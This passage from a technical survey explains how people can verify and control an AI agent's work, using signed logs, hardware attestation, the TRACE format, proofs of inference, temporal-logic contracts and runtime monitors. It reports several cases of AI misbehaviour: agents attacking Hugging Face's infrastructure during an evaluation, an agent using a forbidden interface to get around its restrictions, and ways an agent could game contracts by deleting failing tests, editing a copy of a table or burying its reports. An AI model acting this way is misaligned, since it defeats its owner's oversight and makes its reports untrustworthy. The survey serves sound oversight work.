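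Rhodes and Kang prove this from four conditions. Every lasting change within the declared boundary must require the effector's credentials. The effector must wait for the acknowledgement. No other credentials may work, and nobody may have stolen the recorder's signing key. They also bound the probability that an attacker could produce a record that passes every check although the run broke one of the guarantees:

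$$\Pr[\text{false record passes}] \le \text{negl}(\lambda) + \epsilon_{\text{tc}} + \epsilon_{\text{dep}} + \epsilon_{\text{clock}}.$$

The first term covers broken signatures and hashes, and it becomes negligible as the security parameter $\lambda$ grows, which in practice means longer keys. The other three terms are the probabilities that a change goes unrecorded, that an undeclared input affects a step, and that the recorder's clock runs backwards. Better cryptography can't reduce these. If a settings file that the agent can read contains an old database password that still works, the agent can change the database without going through the effector, and the log may be incomplete. Many small businesses would probably find cleaning up old passwords harder than installing the recorder.

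In a prototype on a single machine, the method added about 2.7 milliseconds to a run. Its checker rejected every simulated attack in 10,000 trials of bypassing the gateway and 10,000 of altering the log. Rhodes and Kang, who work for the company AlphaBitCore, point out that the design guarantees these attacks fail, so the trials confirm that the mechanism works as intended but provide little evidence about a more capable attacker. They also note that a valid record doesn't make an action wise. If the owner's permissions allow the agent to delete old orders, a disastrous deletion will pass every check.

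### Trusted hardware and attestation

All of this assumes that the gateway and the recorder are running the software the agency says they are. An IETF draft by Sokolov explains why a signed log can't establish this. The signature shows which key signed the record, but the software that holds the key also wrote every field, and it may not be the software the agency says is running.

Some processors can run a program in a *trusted execution environment*, which encrypts the program's memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine and from the machine's administrators. When the program starts, the processor computes a hash of the loaded software, called a measurement. It signs the measurement with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for, which produces a signed statement called an *attestation*. The owner, or a service working for the owner, checks the signature and compares the measurement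 with the hash of an inspected version. If the agency had altered the recorder to skip failed tests, the measurement would not match.

A matching measurement at startup does not show what happens to the program later. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) separates evidence into three kinds, about the hardware and its firmware, the software image before it runs, and the running system. The last kind covers the operating system's core and the application. It is particularly important for agents because they may install packages or write new scripts as they work.

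Anyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the chip manufacturer's root keys and firmware, as well as the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that such attacks have already succeeded against Intel's SGX. It also warns that companies are defaulting to trusted hardware because it is available, although cryptographic proofs would require less trust.

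### TRACE

Several companies are trying to standardise this kind of evidence. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open format for signed records of an agent's run. Its developers introduced it in June 2026, and the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, took over its governance in August.

PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, the download page for the software, gives an example record for an agent that processes payments. It binds together the chip's measurement, a hash of the policy and whether the system enforced it, the sensitivity of the data, and several items for which TRACE reuses existing standards:

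| Part of the record | Standard that TRACE reuses |
|---|---|
| The signed envelope around the whole record | EAT |
| The identity of the agent | SPIFFE |
| The model, its version and a hash of its weights | AIBOM formats |
| How someone built the software | SLSA |
| A hash of the tool calls, and their number | MCP and A2A |
| The verifier's judgement of the hardware evidence | EAR |
| An entry in a public, append-only register | SCITT |

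The record contains a hash of the tool calls rather than the calls themselves, so an owner who wants to know whether the agent ran the tests before publishing still needs the full log. The owner can then use the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the log. An attestation of the agent's own machine also can't establish which model answered when the agent calls one on another company's servers.

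OPAQUE developed the format with AMD, Intel and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi. TII (2026) lists these four as founding collaborators and Microsoft as a supporter. Most of them stand to gain from it. OPAQUE sells a platform for running AI on confidential data with this kind of evidence, and AMD and Intel make the chips. In February, OPAQUE raised $24 million at a valuation of about $300 million, from investors that included Intel Capital and TII's parent organisation (OPAQUE, 2026). The backers' support is therefore weak evidence that customers need the format. Their commercial interest doesn't make the format worse, though, and neutral governance should make it harder for one company to control.

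The project is also young. PyPI describes version 0.1 as a developer preview that may change in incompatible ways. The Linux Foundation announced that the Coalition for Secure AI would host the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine later added a correction to *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* stating that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the coalition from their statements. The announcement cites nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so this figure doesn't show how many organisations use TRACE.

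*Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that, according to the project's documentation, TRACE doesn't protect trusted hardware from side-channel attacks or record the model's chain of thought.

### Proving which model produced the text

A customer who pays for a particular model receives only text. The provider could save money by running a smaller model, reducing the precision of its calculations or cutting the answer short. Cryptographic proofs can rule out much of this without trusted hardware. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes the claim to be proved as

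$$y = F(W, x, r),$$

where $y$ is the answer, $F$ is the model's exact calculation, $W$ is its weights, $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is a random seed that the provider did not choose. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a hash that prevents it from swapping them later. It then runs the model and produces a proof that anyone can check without having the weights.

Checking is much faster than rerunning the model because of methods such as *sumcheck*. Suppose the provider claims that

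$$S = \sum_{x_1 \in \{0,1\}} \cdots \sum_{x_n \in \{0,1\}} g(x_1, \ldots, x_n)$$

for some polynomial $g$. Adding up the terms would take $2^n$ evaluations. Instead, the provider sends a polynomial $g_1$ in one variable, which should equal the sum over all the other variables. The checker confirms that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = S$, picks a random number $r_1$, and asks for a proof of the smaller claim that the remaining sum equals $g_1(r_1)$. After $n$ rounds, the checker only has to know the value of $g$ at one random point. A provider that starts with a false sum has to send a wrong polynomial somewhere. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree on at most $d$ points, so a random number from a very large set will almost certainly expose the error. In practice, the provider generates the random numbers by hashing what it has already sent, so the checker doesn't have to take part.

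Solberg's system proved a run of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, over 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words). The proof took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents at public rental prices. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. If each of the 59 actions in a typical coding session needed one model call of that size, proving the session would take about an hour and a half of GPU time and cost about $3.80. This is probably an underestimate, because real sessions often have longer inputs. Each proof is 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

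The proof applies to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding can differ between machines. On ordinary text, this version and the original agreed on the most likely next token in 86.3% of positions. It scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original. A provider would have to serve this slightly weaker version. Repeated proofs would also gradually reveal the weights (Solberg estimates after about 20,000), so the method suits models whose weights are already public.

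FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, keeps a model's weights secret. According to Solberg, it can generate proofs for a model with 400.7 billion parameters at about 111 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. But by default, each proof checks only one output token, the model's most likely next token after a given passage. FlashProve can't detect when a provider has cut an answer short. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as processing the prompt normally.

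These overheads are low by the standards of the field. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, and slowdowns of roughly 10 to 1,000 times in the two systems that report one. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered such proofs as a product. Paying 40 times as much to confirm the model's identity would make little sense for most website repairs, but it might be worthwhile for a medical or financial decision that someone may dispute later.

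Checking only part of the calculation can reduce the cost. Song's FlashProve-Next lets the provider run its model in the normal way and then tests randomly chosen pieces of the work. If a fraction $\sigma$ of a run is wrong, $k$ random checks catch it with probability

$$1 - (1 - \sigma)^k.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $k = 105$, a cheating provider has a $2^{-105}$ chance of escaping detection per attempt, which is low enough even if it tries $2^{64}$ times. But the system always accepts a provider that gets just under half of the work wrong, because that is within the permitted threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10% requires 6.6 times as much proving work. Song argues that common ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, affect far more than half of the calculation. The evidence on speed is still limited. The prototype needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only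 0.6 billion parameters.

Weaker checks take far less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals only the values along a path through the network. An older full proof system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters. *TOPLOC* stores a fingerprint of the model's internal activity, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its own tests. But as Song points out, checking such a fingerprint requires the model's weights, which customers of a closed model don't have.

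### From what ran to how it behaves

OPAQUE's chief executive told Infosecurity Magazine that with general adoption of TRACE, people can prove what agents "actually did". That reasonably describes what a complete log with a valid attestation provides, but people often want to know more before they trust an agent. In the example of the shop's stored pages, customers can still see old prices even when the log is complete, the hashes match, the hardware is genuine and a proof confirms the model.

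OPAQUE also cited an incident in which OpenAI agents, during a cybersecurity evaluation, compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It argued that written policies and sandbox settings don't establish which controls were in force at the time. A TRACE record might have shown which were, but it wouldn't have shown beforehand whether those models were likely to attack another company's systems.

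That requires testing the model, and outsiders have recently gained more access to do so. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more restricted rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The public therefore has to assume that the redactions don't hide anything that would change the conclusions, and that the agreed scope includes the most important risks.

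Evaluations and run records are more useful together. An assessor might find that a version of a model rarely goes beyond its instructions, but this helps the shop's owner only if that version did the work. An attestation or a proof of inference can establish which version ran. Neither can show that a test result holds for a task very different from the tests, which is a serious limitation for an agent that people value for its unexpected solutions.

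Records can still help people decide how much to rely on an agent, even if they don't settle whether the model is well-behaved. An owner who checks 50 logs and finds that the agent always reran the tests has a reason to check for this less often. If the logs also show two unplanned changes to the database, the owner knows to check database changes more closely. Lee and See recommend calibrating reliance in this way, which depends on someone reading or checking the logs.

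### Privacy and the cost of keeping records

The entries themselves take up little space. In Rhodes and Kang's prototype, a run with eight events takes about 1.1 kilobytes after compression, so 10,000 runs a day for 30 days need about 330 megabytes. Replaying a run also requires the files, web pages and tool results that the model received, which Rhodes and Kang estimate could add ten to a hundred times as much, or about 3 to 33 gigabytes.

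Those extra gigabytes also hold the log's sensitive data. Full arguments and outputs from the shop's database could include customers' names, addresses and orders, and an independent custodian would become one more organisation holding them. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format, notes that the EU's AI Act requires automatic recording of events for high-risk AI systems. That can conflict with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues suggest selective recording, redaction and access controls, but say they have not established which of these leave enough detail for an audit.

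Emirdag's draft would let an operator replace a sensitive value with its SHA-256 hash before signing the record. In a dispute, someone who has the original value can show that it matches the hash. A plain hash does little to protect a value like a phone number, because a computer can hash every possible number until it finds the match. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, as long as the random value stays secret. If the chain contains only hashes and the personal data is in a separate file, the shop can also delete a customer's details without breaking the chain.

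Redacting a field also makes it impossible to check any rule that depends on that field. To check whether the agent wrote to the customer table, a program needs the type of each database command and the name of the table, but not the customer's address. The owner therefore has to decide before the run which rules matter, because the scaffold can't later recover a field it never recorded.

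## Obligations written so that a machine can check them

A program can't check a log against a rule like "don't publish untested code" until someone has decided whether a test from yesterday counts, and whether it still counts if the agent has since corrected a typo. A *contract* settles such questions before the run by stating the agent's obligations, and the conditions under which they hold, in a form that a program can check against the log.

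### Commitments and promises

Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which programs with different owners deal with each other, worked on this problem long before language models. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) breaks a commitment into a *debtor*, a *creditor*, the result the debtor owes the creditor, and the group they both belong to, whose norms apply and which can settle disputes. Singh's later retrospective, *Commitments in multiagent systems*, gives the example of an eBay seller who owes a buyer the goods and whom eBay might penalise for not shipping them.

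Most commitments depend on a condition. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2015), in *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols*, write them as

$$C(x, y, r, u),$$

where debtor $x$ commits to creditor $y$ that $u$ will hold if $r$ does. In the shop's reporting rule, $x$ is the agent, $y$ is the owner, $r$ is a departure from the plan and $u$ is a report of it. While the agent follows its plan, it owes no report. A departure *detaches* the commitment, which means that the agent now owes the report outright. Sending the report discharges the commitment, and ending the run without one violates it.

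The parties can also change a commitment. If the owner writes "don't bother telling me about changes to images", that releases the agent from reporting them, so its silence about images is not a breach. If the agent makes the same decision by itself, it cancels the commitment, which Baldoni and colleagues count as a violation if the commitment is already detached.

Singh insists that commitments be judged by observable events rather than by agents' mental states. Earlier agent communication languages defined messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions, which nobody outside the program could check. By contrast, anyone with access to the owner's inbox can check whether a report arrived. The argument applies at least as strongly to language models, because their written reasoning may not reflect how they reached a decision. A rule that the agent must "intend to protect customer data" cannot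 be checked from the log.

Claims can be commitments too. Singh distinguishes practical commitments, which are to bring something about, from *dialectical* ones, which vouch that something is true. An agent that reports "All tests pass" makes a dialectical commitment, and it breaks that commitment if the tests didn't pass, even if it sincerely believed they had because it mistook a text search for a test run.

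Judging by public events works only if the creditor can see them. Baldoni and colleagues compare paying for and collecting goods at a counter, where both sides see everything, with home delivery, where the shopkeeper can't see whether the courier delivered. They also show that two arrangements that are verifiable separately can stop being verifiable when combined. They propose using a claim that someone is accountable for, such as the courier's tracking notice. When the agent hands work to an outside service, the shop's owner is in the same position as that shopkeeper and needs a comparable statement from the service.

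*Promise theory*, which the computer scientist Mark Burgess proposed in 2004, starts from a stricter view of autonomy. Its basic rule, as stated in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026), is that "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." *Program Promises* (2008) defines a promise as a statement of behaviour that nobody has yet verified. *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* (2014) explains that the theory separates promises from obligations because an agent can make a promise freely, while imposing an obligation on another agent may impair that agent's autonomy.

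On this view, the owner's instruction never to write to the customer table guarantees nothing by itself, and the web agency can't promise on the model's behalf to follow it. But the agency can promise to give the agent a read-only password, and the company that runs the database can promise that such a password won't permit changes. Writing the rule as separate promises shows where the protection comes from and which part could fail. It is less helpful after a failure, when the owner wants to know who owed what to whom, which Singh's commitments specify directly.

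### The website rules as formulas

Temporal logic adds words for time to ordinary logic. A version for finite logs suits agents, since their runs end. Each log entry makes some simple statements, called predicates, true or false: *edit* is true if the entry changes a file, and *pass* is true if it records a successful test run. Operators then connect the entries:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
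| $\mathbf{G}\,a$ | $a$ holds at this entry and every later one |
| $\mathbf{F}\,a$ | $a$ holds at this entry or some later one |
| $\mathbf{X}\,a$ | $a$ holds at the next entry |
| $a\,\mathbf{U}\,b$ | $b$ holds now or later, and $a$ holds until then |
| $a\,\mathbf{S}\,b$ | $b$ holds now or held earlier, and $a$ has held since then |

The shop's three obligations become

$$\mathbf{G}\,\lnot\text{write}$$

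$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{publish} \rightarrow (\lnot\text{edit}\;\mathbf{S}\;\text{pass}))$$

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{depart} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{report})$$

where *write* means a change to the customer table. In words, the agent never writes to that table, every publication follows a passed test with no edit in between, and a report eventually follows every departure from the plan.

To check the test rule, a program needs to remember only one thing, whether the current version of the site has passed. If $s_i$ is that fact after entry $i$, then

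$$s_i = \text{pass}_i \lor (\lnot\text{edit}_i \land s_{i-1}), \qquad s_0 = \text{false}.$$

In the run with the late edit, $s$ becomes true when the tests pass at action 40 and stays true until the edit at action 52 makes it false. The agent publishes at action 53 while $s$ is false, so it has broken the rule, regardless of its self-report.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present ContrAgent, a system that checks formulas of this kind against an agent's tool calls. Its language has no "since", but the test rule can do without it. One of their examples allows a refund only after a policy check:

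$$(\lnot\text{refund}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{check}) \lor \mathbf{G}\,\lnot\text{refund}.$$

The second half covers runs with no refund at all. Logicians call this pattern "weak until" and shorten it to $\lnot\text{refund}\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{check}$. The test rule then says that the agent must not publish until a test passes, both at the start and again after every edit:

$$(\lnot\text{publish}\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{pass}) \land \mathbf{G}\,(\text{edit} \rightarrow (\lnot\text{publish}\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{pass})).$$

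A standard method turns any such formula into a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads the log. The test rule needs three states: untested, tested and broken. The same log always produces the same verdict, an advantage over asking a language model to judge.

Anyone who relies on the verdict still has to assume that the log is complete, that each predicate is true when it should be, and that the formula expresses what the owner meant. The predicates are probably the weakest point. *Edit* may miss a script that rewrites a file. *Depart* is harder to define, because a plan has far fewer steps than the log and a program can't easily tell a departure from an ordinary detail. The owner could make the rule checkable by requiring the plan to list the files the agent intends to change and counting a change to any other file as a departure. That would miss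 a new approach that changes the same files.

### Rules with a moment of failure, and rules without one

The customer-table rule and the test rule are *safety properties*. Any log that breaks one of these rules contains a specific entry, such as the publication at action 53, after which nothing can repair the breach. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, use this to find the first step that violates a contract, so that developers can replay the run and debug it from that step. They have not yet reported test results.

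The reporting rule is a *liveness property*, which requires something to happen eventually. If the agent departs from its plan at action 20 and has reported nothing by action 50, it has not broken the rule, because it could still report at action 51. Xiao and colleagues therefore distinguish a formula that is false so far from one that can no longer become true. An obligation still open when the run ends becomes a failure.

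This makes the reporting rule weaker than the owner probably wants. An agent could publish a redesigned checkout page and mention it only in its last message, and the formula would be satisfied. The owner can fix this by adding a deadline:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{depart} \rightarrow (\lnot\text{publish}\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{report})).$$

Under the new rule, the agent must not publish between a departure and its report, so a breach happens at a definite moment. A program can also block a forbidden publication, whereas it can't block a failure to report. The owner should also keep the original rule, because an agent that never publishes would satisfy the new one without reporting anything. A stricter version, $\mathbf{G}\,(\text{depart} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\text{report})$, requires the agent's next action to be the report.

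### Who is at fault

Suppose the shop's test program breaks and reports success without running any tests. The agent then publishes a faulty page, but the log still satisfies the test rule because it shows a pass followed by a publication. The owner needs a contract that makes it possible to trace the failure to the test program.

ContrAgent does this by pairing an *assumption* about the environment with a *guarantee* from the agent. Xiao and colleagues sort the predicates by whether the agent or the environment controls them. The agent controls which tools it calls and with what arguments, while the environment controls the tool results, the user's messages, the permissions and what other agents do. An assumption can use only predicates that the environment controls. Here, the assumption could be that every test run executes at least one test.

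| Assumption | Guarantee | Result at the end of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Held | Held | No breach |
| Held | Broken | The agent is at fault |
| Failed | Held or broken | The environment is at fault, and the contract does not judge the agent |

If the test program is broken, the assumption fails and the owner knows to repair that program. If the tests run properly and the agent publishes after an untested edit, the agent is at fault. An antecedent in Singh's commitments, such as a departure from the plan, creates a duty during the run, whereas an assumption describes what must be true of the surroundings for the contract to apply.

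Under the last row of the table, an agent can break a rule unrelated to the assumption and still satisfy the contract. The contract requires the guarantee to hold only if the assumption holds, so it is satisfied whenever the assumption is false. If the owner put all three rules under the assumption about tests, an agent that overwrote the customer table would satisfy the contract as long as the test program broke, even if it broke afterward. The owner should write a separate contract for each rule, and the one for the customer table should assume nothing. ContrAgent checks each contract independently, so this takes little extra work.

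### Three contract formats from 2026

A shop owner is unlikely to write temporal logic by hand. In ContrAgent, a language model drafts the formulas from a policy document, and a program fills in the predicates from a fixed list. The system then translates each formula back into ordinary language so that a person can check it. It also looks for rules that no run could satisfy together. Xiao and colleagues had people inspect the contracts in their experiments and leave open whether fully automatic translation would be correct.

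*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026; not the Song who developed FlashProve-Next) proposes a contract that business owners can read and approve. It has five parts: the context and required evidence, the requests it covers, the acceptable outcomes, a procedure for reaching a verdict, and limits on things like time and cost. The procedure combines checks in code with grades from a language model, and a run must pass both. If a grader can't decide whether the agent kept a safety rule, that counts as a failure.

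Song's format distinguishes missing evidence from a recorded value of zero. In one example, a program allocates 600 kilowatts of demand across two data centres. One has 400 kilowatts available, and the record for the other is missing. A common programming shortcut treats the missing record as zero and reports a shortage of 200 kilowatts, which may not exist. Under the contract, the program must instead report that it has insufficient evidence and name the missing site. If the record showed zero, the program could report the shortage. This example involves no language model, and Song made up the numbers in the paper's other case study, so no controlled evidence supports the format yet.

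*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) focuses more on what an agent may do next. It proposes a *runtime assurance contract* that covers the limits of the agent's autonomy, which components may do which tasks, how the agent moves from one state to another, who can review its work in time, what it must record, and a set of hard gates. The agent may act only if every applicable gate returns "pass", so a result of "unknown" blocks it. As with the shop's test rule, an approval lapses if the reviewed material changes before the agent acts.

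The gates are an alternative to risk scores, which add up several warning signs and refuse an action if

$$\sum_i w_i m_i \ge \tau,$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if warning sign $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, $w_i$ is its weight and $\tau$ is the threshold. Zabolotnii takes example settings from a vendor's documentation, with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6. No single warning can stop an action at these settings, even if it is a leaked password, because the largest weight is only 0.45.

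Zabolotnii proves that, if each warning sometimes occurs alone, the score and the gates agree on every case exactly when the threshold $\tau$ is no larger than the smallest weight. Any single warning then leads to refusal, as with gates. With a higher threshold, a case that raises only the lowest-weighted warning is not refused. A carefully set score can therefore be as strict as gates, but gates are harder to set wrongly. Neither method catches a problem that no detector flags.

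| | Song | Xiao and colleagues | Zabolotnii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central idea | Acceptable outcomes | Assumptions and guarantees over time | Gates that no good score can offset |
| What gives the verdict | Code and a language model | Code | Code, with human review where required |
| If evidence is missing | The agent abstains or asks a person | Depends on how the author wrote the rule | The agent may not act |
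| Evidence so far | One small program and an invented example | Four benchmarks | Constructed cases |

The formats address different problems, and an owner could combine them. For the website, ContrAgent's formulas fit the three existing rules best, while Song's acceptable outcomes would be better for specifying how fast the pages should load and how current the prices must be.

### Published rules for models

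AI companies also publish obligations in ordinary language, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which describe how each company wants its models to behave. People can read and debate these documents and point to answers that seem to violate them. But a program can't decide from a log whether an answer was honest or an action respected the user's wishes, because neither can be written as a predicate over tool calls.

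Researchers measuring compliance therefore tend to use another model as the judge. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) took eight ethical dimensions from Anthropic's constitution and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score business proposals against them from 1 to 7, five times per proposal. Such scores can show that one group of proposals is better than another, but not that a particular sentence broke a particular rule. They also reflect the judge's mistakes.

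Under the basic rule of promise theory, a company can't strictly promise that its model will be honest, but it can promise to train and test the model for honesty, and outsiders can check whether it did. An owner can also turn part of a broad principle into a narrow rule for one job, which covers much less but can be checked by a program. For example, "Be honest about your work" could become "every claim that tests passed must link to a test run after the last edit".

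### Naming one agent as responsible

A contract has to name who must fulfil it, which is harder when several agents share the work. Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams of nine agents, in which a project manager divided the task among eight coders. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to favour.

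The teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, a team's sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, about three points. So an owner can't infer how a team will behave from the result for a single agent or for another task.

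Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. One change made a coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to edit anyone's files. Another had the project manager write a safety specification and share it with all the coders. The table shows the average gains over the unmodified team on the sepsis task. Its last column shows the share of each gain that disappears after accounting for whether any agent tested the whole system, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

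| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| Lead and specification | 31.8 | 62% |

The lead worked mostly by getting someone to test the whole system and act on the result. The specification hardly changed that behaviour, but it seems to have made each coder more cautious. Alone, the lead gave uneven results across models and the specification helped only modestly. Combining them was the most reliable option, though it only partly closed the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 on the news task. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety, which in Singh's terms gives the obligation eight debtors, worked much less well than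 giving it one, and did not close the gap on the sepsis task. Having agents review each other's work did not close that gap either.

This explanation is less certain than the gains. A language model labelled the agents' behaviour knowing how each run had turned out, although it had to support each label with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap less clearly. All the agents were Claude models. Still, the finding fits Song's rule that every change to a system should have one named owner, and adopting that rule takes almost no effort.

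### Keeping the letter and defeating the purpose

The main objection to contracts is that an inventive agent can satisfy every rule and still produce something the owner would reject. The shop's agent could delete the failing tests and pass the rest. It could copy the customer table, change the copy and point the website at it. It could report a departure from its plan in a file that nobody opens. None of this requires bad intentions, because an agent searching for any solution that meets the conditions may find one of these first.

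A checker can also apply a contract only to the actions it observes. Zabolotnii cites a reported incident in which an agent discovered an interface that let it get around the restrictions on its task. Its instructions explicitly forbade this, but the agent used the interface anyway and saved the method for later. A checker that monitored only the official interface would have detected no breach.

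Rules about steps can also cause good work to be marked as a failure. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded customer-service conversations against 37 rules from the companies' policies. Claude 3.7 completed 25–60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the type of business, but never did so without breaking a rule. Much of this was due to one rule, which forbade sending text to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. At least 97% of the successful conversations broke this rule, and the contract counted this minor matter of form as heavily as a missing identity check. Without that rule, the share of tasks completed four times with no breach rose from zero to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three types of business.

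Song replies that a contract should state acceptable outcomes and leave the steps to the agent unless their order matters. When Song's program allocates 1,300 kilowatts between two sites, the contract accepts any split that adds up to 1,300 and keeps each site within its capacity. For the website, the owner could require that every displayed price match the database to within a minute, and that all the original tests still exist and pass. The agent could then combine the forty queries, store finished pages and refresh them when a price changes, or use a method the owner has never heard of, but storing pages for an hour regardless of price changes would break the contract.

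This is a good reply, but it doesn't remove the problem. The owner still has to think of old prices before writing a rule about them, and an inventive agent is useful partly because it does things the owner hasn't thought of. Outcome rules can be gamed too. Song notes that an agent could pass its safety checks by referring every decision to a person, and proposes a limit on unnecessary referrals. Checking the outcome can also be too late. A rule against writing to the customer table is better than a test that finds the agent has already overwritten it.

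Song therefore treats the contract as something people revise. Reviewers look at runs that match none of the expected situations and decide whether the agent made a mistake or the contract left something out. The agent may never change the criteria it is judged by. After the first complaint about an old price, the owner adds the rule about prices, and later runs have to meet it. This works best for recurring jobs where a first failure is tolerable. Song concedes that open-ended creative applications may not benefit from such contracts.

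## Enforcing obligations while the agent works

A program that checks the log after a run can show the shop's owner that the agent published an untested page, but by then customers have seen it. The same check can run before each action. A *monitor* is a program that checks the agent's tool calls and reports, blocks or changes those that would break a contract.

### How a monitor handles a tool call

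Every tool call passes through the scaffold, so engineers usually put the monitor there. Claude Code, for example, lets a separate program inspect each call and block it before it runs.

The monitor first turns the call into a typed event, a record in a fixed format. An agent can read a file with a dedicated tool, with a shell command or as one part of a larger request, and a rule about reading files must cover all three. For each event, *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records the kind of action, its arguments by name, whether it succeeded, and a shortened copy of its output.

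The monitor then compares the event with the contract and its record of the run so far. It can allow the call, block it, alter it or hold it until a person decides. If the call goes ahead, the monitor also reads the result, because a call to run tests doesn't show whether they passed.

The end of the website run might look like this:

| Action | Tool call | Has the current version passed its tests? | Monitor's response |
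|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | Edit the product page | No | Allow |
| 40 | Run the tests | Yes, once the result arrives | Allow |
| 46 | Delete duplicate customer records | Yes | Block (customer-table rule) |
| 51 | Time the product page | Yes | Allow |
| 52 | Edit the product page again | No | Allow |
| 53 | Publish the site | No | Block (test rule) |

A blocked call never ran, so the monitor removes it from the history it uses for later checks. It also sends the agent a message explaining why the call was blocked. In ContrAgent, which Xiao and colleagues built to check temporal formulas, this message includes the rule and the missing step. Here it would be something like "publish rejected: run the tests first". The agent can then run the tests and try again. The owner could also have the monitor run the tests itself, or ask for permission to publish without them.

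### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only halt the program it watches. Such a monitor sees only one run, and only up to the present. It can't allow a violation that a later step might repair, because the run might end first. It also has to reject every bad run after a finite number of steps.

Schneider proved that any rule enforceable under these conditions is a safety property, the kind of rule in which every breach has a moment after which nothing can repair it. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of acceptable runs, $\sigma[..i]$ the first $i$ steps of a run $\sigma$, and $\tau$ any continuation. Then $\Gamma$ is a safety property if

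$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \tau:\; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma.$$

In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller's program from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't make the program deliver, because a program that stops after receiving payment breaks no rule the monitor can enforce.

There are also safety properties that halting an agent can't enforce. Suppose the shop's agent has to report a departure from its plan within ten minutes. Halting the agent doesn't stop the ten minutes from running out. If the agent instead has to report within ten actions, halting it can enforce the limit, because a halted agent takes no further actions, but the owner still gets no report.

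Rules about what information a page reveals are harder still to enforce. Whether a published page leaks customer data depends on what the agent would have published if the data had been different, but a monitor observes only the run that happened. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as no publication after reading the customer table, but this would also block many harmless pages.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses monitors that can halt a program, suppress a single action and let the run continue, or insert a new action. Being able to suppress and insert actions lets a monitor enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

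The shop's reporting rule is a liveness property, so a monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce it. A monitor that can insert actions could send the owner a report itself when the run ends. That would satisfy the formula, but the report could only list the unplanned changes, not explain them, because the monitor has no access to the agent's reasons.

With ContrAgent, the agent writes the required reports itself. If a session ends before the agent has sent one, ContrAgent sends the agent a message requesting it. If a rule requires the report to be the agent's next action, ContrAgent rejects every other action until the agent sends it.

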